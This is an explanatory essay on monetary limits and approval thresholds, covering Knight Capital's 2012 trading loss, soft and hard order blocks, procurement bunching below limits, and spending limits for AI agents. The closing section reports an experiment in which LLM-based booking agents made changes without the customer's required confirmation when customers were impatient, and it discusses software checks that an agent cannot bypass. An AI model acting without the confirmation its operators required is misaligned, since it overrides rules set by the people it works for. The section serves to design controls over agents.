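The brokerage Merrill Lynch set some of its hard blocks so high that they were useless. According to the SEC (2016), it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, or about 63 days of trading in one order. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

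A firm can set much lower thresholds for soft blocks, because a trader can release a valid order with an extra click. But most warnings are then false alarms. Suppose a desk sends 20,000 baskets a year, and ten of them are mistakes worth more than $100 million.

| Threshold | Valid baskets above it | Mistaken baskets above it | Valid baskets for each mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
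| $4 billion | 4 | 6 | 0.7 |

A hard block at $100 million would hold up eight valid baskets every working day. A warning at the same level would avoid these delays, but traders would see 200 false alarms for each real mistake and would soon learn to dismiss them. At $4 billion, a hard block would hold up only four valid baskets a year and stop six of the ten mistakes. The desk would still need warnings for the other four.

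Citigroup's traders seem to have become used to warnings. In November 2020, one dismissed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders saw it frequently. The PRA reports that a few months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

Warnings would work better if there were fewer of them and they required more than a click. ESMA suggests making the trader enter the order's details again. That would catch many slips, but Citigroup's trader might have typed 58,000,000 into the same field a second time. It would be better to make the trader type the total value, since it is hard to type 196,000,000,000 while believing that the order is for $58 million. When the usual price is missing, the software should use another figure, such as the previous day's closing price, as FINRA recommends. If there is no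 usable price, the system should block the basket instead of displaying a warning without a total.

FINRA also recommends that staff write down why they released an order after a warning, and that a supervisor review these reasons separately. This takes time, so it is practical only if warnings are fairly rare.

Firms have strong reason to put a hard block on very large baskets, because valid ones are rare and a single mistake can cost tens of millions of dollars. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block for nine years, evidently without too much disruption. The Citigroup case is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks, because when a trader reads a warning and corrects the order, there is no loss for a regulator to report. Firms could measure how well warnings work by recording how often they appear and how often traders then change or cancel the order.

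## Firm-wide trading limits and the Knight Capital loss

A trading program can ruin a firm even if each order it sends is ordinary. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made four million trades of about 100 shares each and lost more than $460 million. A limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped any of them. A firm-wide limit applies to the total of everything the firm has bought, sold and ordered, and blocks the next order once that total is too high.

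### The rule came before the loss

American law already required such a limit. The SEC proposed its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, gives 3 November 2010 as the date of adoption. Most of the rule applied to shares from 14 July 2011, but the SEC postponed the part on firm-wide limits until 30 November. That part had been in force for eight months when Knight's router malfunctioned. According to the SEC (2013), Knight's was the first case it brought under the rule, and the firm agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty.

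Clause (c)(1)(i) of *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set credit and capital thresholds "in the aggregate" beforehand and to reject any order that would exceed them. Credit thresholds apply to customers' trading, and capital thresholds apply to the broker's own. The rule doesn't specify amounts. In answers published in 2014, the SEC's staff left the amounts to the broker's business judgment, but expected the broker to be able to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully limit its exposure.

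The broker must reject an excessive order before it reaches an exchange. Some brokers had asked about systems that let such an order through and immediately try to cancel it. The staff said these don't comply, because the order may trade before it is canceled.

The staff say a broker's "aggregate" threshold only has to count orders for securities that it sends to exchanges and similar venues. If a customer with a $5 million threshold has bought $4 million of shares and $10 million of index futures, it can still buy another $1 million of shares. The broker should consider the futures when it sets the threshold, but its software needn't count them.

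Every year the chief executive must certify that the firm has reviewed its controls and that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the loss. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation but accepted that it was a drafting error. The chief executive believed the controls complied, and so did the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements.

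The review behind the certificate was weak, so better wording would hardly have helped. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete, and an early version left out a trading group that produced a large share of Knight's orders.

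### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into child orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August.

Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the router which function to run. This was safe only if the old code was gone from every server.

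Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

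Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in the shares of 154 companies. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

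### Why the controls didn't stop it

Knight traded 397 million shares in four million executions, averaging 99 shares each. The final positions work out to about $1,700 per execution. A size limit low enough to stop orders this small would also have stopped nearly all of Knight's normal business. Checks on the parent orders wouldn't have helped either, because those customer orders were small and correct.

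Knight did have a limit that was low enough, a $2 million gross position limit on its 33 Account, which held trades that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. The unwanted trades reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a constant pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. By the end they totaled more than 3,000 times the limit.

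But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The limit was on gross exposure, which was the right measure here because the purchases and short sales nearly offset each other, leaving a net position of only $350 million. Société Générale had made the opposite mistake with Kerviel, enforcing his limit but measuring it on net exposure.

Knight relied on people watching a monitoring program called PMON to enforce the $2 million limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but PMON didn't display the limits, so users had to know them already. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and in heavy trading it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell quickly where the new ones came from.

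Knight's price collar didn't help either. It prevented the router from buying at more than 9.5% above the best price available when the parent order arrived, or selling at more than 9.5% below it. But it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. Even if the collar had applied, it would probably have taken effect late and in a minority of the companies. The SEC counted 37 companies whose share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

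Knight staff had also received a warning. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Continuously comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would probably have worked best. Each customer order led to an average of 1.9 million shares traded, so the mismatch would have shown up almost immediately. The SEC faulted Knight for having no such check.

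Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they breached a limit on profit and loss. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then made that system stop quoting after a trade, but didn't consider whether its other systems needed something similar.

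### A mistake with no amount

The technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth server. No monetary approval threshold, however low, would have applied to that work, because copying a file has no dollar amount. The SEC found that Knight did not require a second technician to review changes to the router's code, and that a simple double check could have averted the loss.

The furniture importer requires approval for a new supplier account number whatever the payment amount. A trading firm should likewise require approval for any change to the software that sends orders, because such a change could lose the firm's entire capital.

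The second technician would need a list of servers from somewhere other than the first technician's notes. A program could do this check better by comparing the code on all eight servers and preventing the router from starting if they differ. Neither check would have revealed that Power Peg's counter had stopped working in 2005. To deal with that fault, Knight would have needed to retest the old code or delete it.

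It is hard to list in advance every change that could go wrong, but a money limit can contain the losses from mistakes that nobody predicted. Knight needed that limit as well as the review, which would have made this mistake less likely.

### Open orders and the speed of the count

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting to trade. In a fast system, this omission can make a limit far too loose. Suppose a desk has a $10 million limit, a faulty program sends $10 million of orders a second, and the desk's software records each trade one second late. If the software counts only completed trades, its total will reach $10 million after two seconds, when the program has already sent $20 million of orders.

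The excess is the rate of trading multiplied by the delay. At Knight's average pace, a ten-second delay would have added about $25 million. To avoid the excess, the software must subtract each order from the remaining allowance when it sends the order, which is also when the SEC's staff expect a broker to count it.

Counting every open order in full causes trouble for market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell the same shares. Most of their offers never trade, but the rule covers them. A market maker can instead calculate the worst position it could end up with in each company. If it holds *h* dollars of shares, with open orders to buy *b* and to sell *s*, its largest possible exposure is the larger of

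|*h* + *b*| and |*h* − *s*|.

Suppose a firm holds $10 million of a company's shares, with open orders to buy $5 million and sell $30 million. If only the purchases go through, it will own $15 million. If only the sales go through, it will be short $20 million. It should count the larger figure, $20 million, towards its limit, rather than the $45 million total of its shares and orders. It then adds up the figures for all companies without offsetting one against another.

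A firm that trades on several exchanges also has to apply its limit to all of them combined, and checking every order against a central total takes time. The SEC accepts a simpler method, which is to divide the limit among the exchanges. If a firm with a $100 million limit assigns $25 million to each of four exchanges, it can't exceed the limit even if the programs trading on them never communicate. But it may use up its share on one exchange while it has plenty left on the other three.

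### Stopping a firm's trading

An automatic stop rejects new orders that would take the total over the limit. A kill switch also cancels orders that haven't traded yet, and a person or a program can trigger it.

The earlier a stop acts, the more it saves. The table assumes that Knight's positions grew at a constant pace and that its loss was always about 6.9% of their value.

| Time until the router stops | Gross position | Loss |
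|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real figures for the early minutes were probably lower, because only one server ran the faulty code until staff removed the new code from the others. Smaller positions are also easier to sell without moving the price. Still, a few minutes' delay while people discussed the problem would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

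Connecting the limit to the router mattered much more than choosing the right figure. A $2 million stop might have been a nuisance for a firm of Knight's size, since the 33 Account also held positions from other sources. But at the same pace, even a $100 million stop, fifty times the official limit, would have triggered after about 41 seconds and kept the loss to around $7 million.

Stopping trading can also lose a firm money. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and plans to sell $50 million of index futures a moment later to protect itself against a general fall in prices. If the stop comes between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without a hedge, and a 1% fall costs it $500,000. Citigroup lost money in a similar way in 2018, when only one of two matching orders went through.

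For Knight this cost would have been small. After one minute at the average pace, its purchases would have exceeded its short sales by about $8 million, so a 1% fall in the whole market would have cost it about $80,000, while another minute of trading would have cost about $10 million.

After a stop, a firm can reduce the problem by still allowing orders that shrink a position. This works only if its records are accurate, and Knight's monitor was least accurate when trading was heaviest. A program with a faulty record might sell a position that the firm had already sold, and so create a new one in the opposite direction. A person should probably approve these orders, on a system separate from the one that failed.

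Customers also suffer because their orders go unfilled. The router carried about 1% of trading in American listed shares, while Knight carried about 10% in total. A switch that disconnected only the router would have interrupted roughly a tenth of Knight's business, so staff would have had less reason to hesitate to use it. A firm can first disconnect the account or router that has breached its limit, then disconnect more systems if the positions keep growing.

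Someone also has to know that they are allowed to press the switch, and Knight had no procedure for this. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A numerical threshold, such as any unexplained position above $20 million, would help because people looking for a bug tend to believe they are about to find it and may wait too long to disconnect the system.

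The SEC's staff says a firm may raise the limit after a stop if the circumstances justify it, provided the firm follows its own procedures and records its reasons. At Knight, raising the limit to let trading continue would have been disastrous. Whoever approves an increase should first have an explanation of what used up the old limit. FINRA still finds firms that change their thresholds during the day without approval.

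A broker can also use controls that an exchange provides, which don't run on the broker's own faulty software. FINRA criticizes brokers that let the exchange choose the thresholds or don't understand how these controls work.

### Rules and cases since 2012

Brokers in the United States already had to set aggregate limits, so most of what followed the Knight Capital loss was enforcement and guidance. The SEC staff published its answers in 2014. FINRA issued guidance on supervising algorithmic trading in 2015, and in 2016 it issued a notice on the qualification and registration of people involved in algorithmic trading.

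In 2014, the SEC also adopted Regulation SCI, which sets standards for the computer systems of exchanges and other market infrastructure. The failures it addresses, like Knight's missed server, are often not tied to a dollar amount. Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9M for Opening Auction Glitch* reports that the New York Stock Exchange failed to run the opening auctions for some securities and didn't know for nearly 90 minutes how many were affected.

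The European Union's main rules for firms are in its 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, which has applied since January 2018. It requires pre-trade checks and a kill switch, and Article 8 requires a firm to set limits on an algorithm's orders and positions before deploying it. A software change has no monetary amount of its own, but these limits cap how much the changed software can trade. Such a limit would have helped Knight if it had covered every order carrying the new program's flag, including those handled by the eighth server.

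Recent American cases involve much smaller orders. On 7 March 2025 the investment bank UBS received an order for 100,000 warrants, which give the right to buy a company's shares at a set price. They were on offer at $0.041 each, so the order should have cost about $4,100. According to Cboe's *Letter of Consent*, a settlement between UBS and an exchange run by the American company Cboe, a soft block paused the order because it was large compared with the warrant's usual daily volume. Staff released it, and UBS's system applied no further controls to orders released this way.

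The algorithm split the order into smaller ones and set a maximum price for each based on the current market price. As the purchases pushed the price up, the maximum rose with it, and some warrants traded for more than $4,500. At the highest price, $4,583.56, the full order would have cost $458 million, about as much as Knight lost. Staff could have entered a fixed maximum price before releasing the order, but UBS didn't require them to. The exchanges canceled all trades at $0.04 or more from those few minutes. Cboe dates the settlement to 5 August 2026.

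A coding error also caused the other case. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker that paused customers' orders above 40% of a stock's average daily volume, but not orders routed internally. Its software wrongly classified one algorithm as internal, so in January 2023 an order to sell 140,000 shares, nearly four times the daily average, skipped the check. The price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute, and Nasdaq canceled 76 trades.

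At the starting price, those shares were worth only $18,200. A firm-wide limit would not have stopped either order, because no sensible capital threshold is that low. Since such a limit is meant to protect the firm's capital, a rarely traded security needs a separate limit based on its own volume and price.

The fines in these cases were also small. UBS agreed to pay $15,000 to each of two Cboe exchanges, although it had paid $120,000 over similar failings in 2021. The other broker paid $70,000, after an earlier fine of $125,000. Even Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of its trading loss. A broker's strongest reason to maintain good limits is therefore the money it could lose, and that reason is weaker when it expects an exchange to cancel the worst trades.

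## How the amount is chosen, and what people do just below it

Regulators mostly let each firm choose the amounts. A firm can estimate a sensible approval threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the losses it prevents. But employees know the threshold, and some arrange their payments to stay below it.

### A threshold from costs

Checking a payment takes a few minutes whether it is for $500 or $500,000, but a mistake in the larger payment can cost a thousand times as much. Above some amount, therefore, a review saves more than it costs.

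Let *c* be the cost of a review, *p* the chance that the payment is wrong, *q* the chance that the review catches the error, and *r* the share of the money that the company could recover anyway. Reviewing a payment of amount *A* saves *p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *A* on average, so the review pays when

*A* > *c* / (*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*)).

As an invented example, suppose a review costs $15, one payment in 2,000 is wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and the company could recover half the money without a review. The threshold is then $100,000, the amount at which a review breaks even. Reviewing 2,000 payments of that size costs $30,000. On average, one of them is wrong, and the review has a 60% chance of catching it and saving $50,000, for an average saving of $30,000.

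The threshold varies greatly with the type of payment. The next table keeps the $15 cost and the 60% catch rate, and its other figures are also invented.

| Payment | Chance of error | Share recoverable anyway | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier | 1 in 2,000 | Half | $100,000 |
| Regular supplier, by a method that allows no recovery | 1 in 2,000 | None | $50,000 |
| New supplier or new account number | 1 in 50 | Half | $2,500 |
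| New supplier, by a method that allows no recovery | 1 in 50 | None | $1,250 |

A company with a single threshold for all payments will therefore review too many payments to regular suppliers, too few to new ones, or both. The furniture importer's $25,000 threshold would be right if one payment in 500 were wrong and the other figures matched the first row. But the importer may not know its error rate that precisely. If one payment in 2,000 is wrong, a company that makes 5,000 payments a year will average two or three errors a year, but could easily have none or five in any one year.

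The formula's most important assumption is that the chance of error doesn't depend on the amount. Typing errors break this assumption. Suppose a company sends 10,000 payments of $4,000 a year and ten of $40,000, and the clerk adds a zero to one in 2,000 of the smaller ones. The company will then send fifteen payments of $40,000, five of them wrong. Reviewing each of the fifteen would save $3,600 on average, even though $40,000 is well below the $100,000 threshold.

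The formula also assumes that a review costs the same for every amount. If a review delays a payment by a day and the supplier charges 5% a year for lateness, the delay costs 1.37 cents per $100. With the figures for a regular supplier, the review saves only 1.5 cents per $100, so the delay raises the threshold from $100,000 to about $1.15 million. A company that pays large invoices on their due date should review them before that date.

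The assumed catch rate may also be too high. In the nursing simulation described earlier, two nurses caught about a third of the errors that one would have missed, and at that rate the threshold would be almost $180,000. A very low threshold can also reduce the catch rate by giving the approver more payments than she has time to read.

Finally, the formula treats one loss of $100,000 as no worse than ten of $10,000. If a single large loss could bankrupt a company, the company should choose a lower threshold than the formula gives.

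### Why head offices delegate small decisions

Economists have studied a related problem inside large companies. A division manager knows more than head office about which projects are worthwhile, but enjoys running a bigger division and so wants to spend too much. Head office can either investigate a project, at a cost, or let the manager decide.

In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) explain budgets as a response to this problem. In their model, head office gives the manager an initial spending allowance. The manager can ask for more, but the request may trigger an audit. They predict that managers will invest too little when capital is highly productive and too much when it isn't. For example, a manager with a $50,000 allowance might pass up good projects in a year with $80,000 of them, and spend the whole $50,000 in a year with only $30,000.

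A later model, *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), treats delegation as a way to save on investigations, so head office delegates more when investigations are expensive. The threshold formula gives the same result, since doubling the cost of a review doubles the threshold. *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) offers some support, finding that chief executives delegate more when they are overloaded and less when they know a lot about the project. A review costs the firm more when the executive is overloaded and less when the executive already knows the project.

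Reviewing a project can also make the manager less truthful. *Decision Processes, Agency Problems, and Information* (Marino and Matsusaka, 2005) compares letting the manager decide with letting head office reject projects. The company approves too many projects when the manager decides, but the manager distorts the information about them when head office can reject them. A manager who knows that head office rejects any project expected to earn less than 10% has a reason to forecast 11%. Which procedure is better depends on how badly the manager's interests conflict with the company's, the quality of the information, and the project's risk. An approver will probably catch fewer bad projects than typing errors, because a clerk who mistypes an amount isn't trying to hide it.

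These models either cover one or two decisions or leave out the choice between auditing a project and cutting later budgets. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) models projects that arrive one after another indefinitely. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement combines a spending account with an approval threshold. The manager pays for small projects from the account, which head office gradually refills. Head office audits each project above the threshold and, if it is justified, pays for all of it without drawing on the account.

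The account discourages waste because money the manager spends today isn't available for tomorrow's projects. An audit also discourages waste, but without shrinking the account. The cost of an audit is fixed, whereas the harm from draining the account grows with the size of the project, so head office should audit only the large ones. Malenko also finds that head office should audit a large project even when the account could cover it. If several kinds of audit are available, head office should set several thresholds and use more thorough and expensive audits for larger projects. The importer's approval matrix, which adds the managing director above $60,000, has a similar structure.

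Suppose the importer gives its warehouse manager a $50,000 account and a $30,000 approval threshold. The manager wants a $40,000 forklift. If she submits the purchase and it is approved, her account stays at $50,000. If she splits it into two $20,000 payments to avoid review, only $10,000 remains. Splitting is attractive when small payments cost the manager nothing, so deducting them from her account removes much of the incentive.

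An older model, in *Decentralization of the Capital Budgeting Authority*, uses two limits to decide which proposals a division can approve alone, which it can reject alone, and which it must send to head office. Head office then doesn't have to read proposals that are obviously good or hopeless.

Large companies delegate much of their capital spending. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed finance chiefs at Western European companies with several lines of business. Nearly all the companies required head office to approve major investments, but on average about 40% of capital spending needed no explicit approval. The finance chiefs also confirmed that division managers try to build empires and submit biased forecasts. The survey dates from 2010, and only 115 of the 992 invited companies replied. Companies with revenue above €10 billion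 made up 22% of those that replied but under 10% of those invited (*Internet Appendix*, 2022), so the results describe very large companies best.

### Contracts that bunch below a limit

The best evidence on how people react to a threshold comes from government purchasing, where the limits are public and officials must record each contract. Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Before it, officials generally had to let any qualified company bid for a contract. For contracts they expected to be worth less than a set amount, the reform let them choose at least five companies and invite only those. For construction, the amount was 20 million koruna, or about $1 million.

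An earlier version of the study, in Palguta's dissertation (2016), describes more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010, worth $52 billion. The rule applied to the value officials estimated before bidding, and companies could bid above that estimate. An official who wanted to choose the bidders for a project worth 21 million koruna could estimate it at 19.9 million.

Palguta and Pertold drew a smooth curve through the number of contracts at each value, leaving out the last 750,000 koruna below the limit, and then compared the actual number of contracts in that range with the curve. They found 581 more construction contracts than the curve predicted, 282 more for goods and 501 more for services. These extra contracts made up 11% of all the contracts officials awarded under the new procedure.

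A smooth curve can mislead, because people favor round numbers such as 20 million. The second method therefore compared the same ranges before and after the reform. The number of contracts within 250,000 koruna below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The official limit for construction did not change between 2007 and 2010, and the cluster stayed just below it. If the cluster had reflected a real need for projects of that size, it should have moved up as building costs rose.

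Some officials elsewhere behave similarly. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found substantial bunching below the limits for Italian public works, but apparently only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. *Third parties' opportunism and renegotiations in public contracts* (Cavalieri) again found contracts bunched near a threshold after Italy changed its limits in 2016.

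A company can look for the same pattern in its own records. Suppose the importer usually makes about 40 payments in each $1,000 band around its $25,000 threshold, but one year it finds 95 in the band just below the threshold and 12 in the band just above. The 28 payments missing above the threshold account for only about half of the 55 extra ones below it. The others may be parts of larger payments, such as a $49,000 invoice paid in two halves. A clerk may split an invoice only to avoid waiting for the manager, so the pattern doesn't prove fraud, but the payments still skip a review that the company wanted.

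### Whether discretion raises costs

Palguta and Pertold also looked at who won the contracts. Czech law allowed companies to issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so nobody could trace the owners. After the reform, the share of construction contracts just below the limit that went to such companies roughly tripled, rising by about 3 percentage points from a low base. The share rose by about one point for services and didn't change significantly for goods, which are easier to price and showed weaker bunching.

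These companies also charged more relative to the official estimate. Just below the limit, anonymous construction companies' prices, as a percentage of the estimate, were 8.9 points higher than other companies' prices. For services, the difference was 6.3 points. That suggests corruption but doesn't prove it. If an official records a 21.5 million koruna project as 19.9 million and then pays a fair price, the project will look 8% too expensive. The data also didn't cover the quality of the work, later changes to the contract or the cost of running the auctions.

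Letting officials choose the bidders can save money too, since they can leave out companies that did poor work before. Palguta cites research by Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo in which flexible procedures did no harm and sped up purchasing. Palguta also cites a study by Coviello and Mariniello in which weaker publicity requirements made results worse.

Another chapter of Palguta's dissertation suggests that scrutiny explains part of the difference. Czech parties need 5% of the vote to win council seats, so Palguta compared councils where a party had just reached 5% with those where one had just missed it. An additional party on the council raised the use of invited bidding by 8 to 21 percentage points, but it also lowered prices by 6 to 7 points relative to the estimates and made contracts for political donors less likely. The additional party may have lowered prices in other ways, so this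 doesn't isolate the effect of discretion. Still, the result makes it unlikely that discretion always wastes money, and discretion seems to do the most harm when nobody else is monitoring how it is used.

Bunching makes this question hard to study. Comparing contracts just below a limit with those just above it isolates the effect of the procedure only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and they are not if officials push particular contracts below the limit.

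### Dealing with split payments

A company can add related payments together before comparing them with the threshold. If the importer adds up everything it pays a supplier within 30 days, two payments of $20,000 count as $40,000 and need approval. This also catches honest purchases, since a supplier that delivers $10,000 of timber every week would exceed $25,000 in the third week. A dishonest clerk can still get around the rule by dividing the money between two suppliers with the same owner, which the importer won't notice if the owner is anonymous. Adding up payments doesn't stop false estimates either. Czech officials already had to estimate the value of a whole project, and they manipulated that figure. A company should therefore require a new approval if the final price exceeds the threshold.

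A second option is to review some payments below the threshold at random. If the importer reviews 5% of them and catches 60% of the bad ones it reviews, it catches 3% of all bad payments below the threshold. A clerk who makes ten fraudulent payments then has a 26% chance of getting caught, and one who makes fifty has a 78% chance. But most of the money has gone by the time the clerk is caught.

Random reviews are also a poor way to find honest mistakes. With the earlier figures for a regular supplier, reviewing a $5,000 payment costs $15 and saves 75 cents on average. The reviews make sense only if they deter theft. With a 3% chance of getting caught, a clerk who cares only about money will still steal $20,000 unless the punishment would cost more than about $650,000. Prison and a lost career may be enough to deter an employee, but they are unlikely to deter a thief abroad with a stolen password.

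A company can also keep the threshold secret so that nobody knows which amount to stay below, but staff will gradually learn it by seeing which payments the software holds. Someone who knows only that the threshold is below $100,000 can find it to within $1,600 in six attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. The software could instead pick a new random threshold between $15,000 and $25,000 for every payment, so a $20,000 payment would need approval half the time. Honest staff would then struggle to predict when a supplier will be paid. A government can hardly keep a limit secret where the law sets the amount.

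### Why fixed amounts age

Like trading limits, approval thresholds go out of date. Citigroup's price control ended up too loose, but a fixed threshold becomes stricter as prices rise. At 3% annual inflation, a $25,000 threshold would have to reach about $33,600 after ten years to cover the same purchases. Until somebody raises it, the manager has to approve more and more ordinary invoices. Inflation enters the formula through the cost of a review, since a manager whose salary doubles costs twice as much per check.

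The United States adjusts most of its federal purchasing thresholds every five years, using a consumer price index. The latest changes took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The micro-purchase threshold, below which officials can generally buy without seeking competing quotes, rose from $10,000 to $15,000. The simplified acquisition threshold, below which they can use simpler procedures, rose from $250,000 to $350,000.

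Between 2022 and 2024, the government made about 562,000 awards a year of up to $10,000 and another 49,000 between $10,000 and $15,000. Raising the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 therefore increases the number of micro-purchases by about 9%. The higher simplified acquisition threshold affects only about 5,000 more awards a year. Some commenters wanted Congress to raise the thresholds further, to $25,000 for micro-purchases and $500,000 for simplified acquisitions.

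The adjustments are uneven because the law requires the results to be rounded. The micro-purchase threshold rose by half, while a $15 million ceiling on certain simplified purchases stayed the same because its adjusted value fell just short of the amount needed to round up. The law also excludes some thresholds from adjustment. For construction work covered by federal wage rules, the micro-purchase threshold is still $2,000. Several people asked the agencies to raise the wage-rule thresholds too, but the agencies replied that they had no authority to do so.

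Inflation doesn't explain every increase. The simplified acquisition threshold was $150,000 when Palguta was writing and has more than doubled in about ten years, much faster than consumer prices have risen.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of payments, so having more of them is not in itself a reason to raise the threshold. If the importer's business grows tenfold, the finance manager may have to approve 200 payments a week instead of 20, and she will want a higher threshold. But if each review was worth $15 before, it still is, and the importer should hire a second approver instead. Raising the threshold makes sense only if reviews have become more expensive or less effective, or if the larger company can more easily absorb a loss.

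Adjusting for inflation also doesn't account for changes in how a company pays. If the importer switches to a payment method that doesn't allow recovery, the formula lowers the threshold for regular suppliers from $100,000 to $50,000, while adjusting for inflation would keep raising it.

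## Spending limits for AI agents

The furniture importer could let an AI agent buy its timber, office supplies and software. It could write "never spend more than $500 on one order" in the agent's instructions, but nothing would stop the payment if the agent ignored them. AI agents run on language models, which can give different answers to the same request and sometimes make things up. A limit reliably blocks a payment only if ordinary software checks the amount against it and the agent can't bypass that software.

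An experiment with airline bookings suggests how easily an instruction can fail to constrain an agent. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested customer-service agents that were instructed to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. An agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5 always complied when the simulated customers were cooperative, but it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs when they were impatient. An agent built on GPT-4.1, an older model, did so in 13 of 50 runs with impatient customers.

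Sikaroudi then used software to withhold the booking tools until the customer said yes, which stopped the unconfirmed changes. That result was guaranteed, because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The restricted agents also completed about as many tasks as the others, which is the more useful finding.

### Where the check belongs

In an April 2026 IMF note, Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment by an AI agent into three layers, and the spending limit belongs in the second.

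| Layer | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and orchestration | The agent interprets a goal, compares offers and proposes a payment | The agent chooses a timber supplier and proposes to pay $3,200 |
| Control and authorization | Software applies fixed rules to the proposal | The software compares $3,200 with the limits and looks for the supplier on an approved list |
| Settlement | A payment system moves the money | The bank pays the supplier, and the payment is final |

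If the second layer rejects the payment, the agent can revise it, perhaps by finding cheaper timber. The software can use a fraud score from another AI system, but fixed rules still determine the result. This layered design is a principle, and not every existing system follows it.

The second layer can't check whether the purchase makes sense. If the agent orders oak when the workshop needs pine, the payment will go through as long as the price and supplier are acceptable, and the limit will only cap the cost of the mistake.

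### Signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2 sets limits through mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money.

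AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them. If the buyer is present, they see the final checkout, with its items and price, and approve that purchase. If the buyer is absent, the process has five steps.

1. The agent turns the request into conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, and repeats them back to the buyer.
2. The buyer approves the conditions on a screen that ordinary software controls, without AI. This produces "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.
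3. The agent finds tickets, and the merchant signs a checkout with the exact items and price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout and sends them along with the open ones.
5. The merchant compares the checkout with the buyer's conditions. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment details, does the same for the payment. If either check fails, the purchase stops.

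The conditions on a payment can include a budget, a range of amounts, and permitted payees and dates, according to a guide by the company Eco. Amounts are among the easiest conditions to check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants two tickets for at most $1,000 and "close to the main stage". Any program can compare a price with $1,000, but it can't check whether a seat is "close" until somebody lists the acceptable seats. A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can require the buyer to return to confirm.

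A mandate also has to prevent repeat purchases. If an agent used the same $1,000 mandate to buy $900 of tickets twice, each purchase would be within the limit, but the buyer would pay $1,800. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so relying on the agent to obey this rule would be unwise. The credential provider should keep its own record of the purchases made under each mandate.

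### Payment tokens and cards

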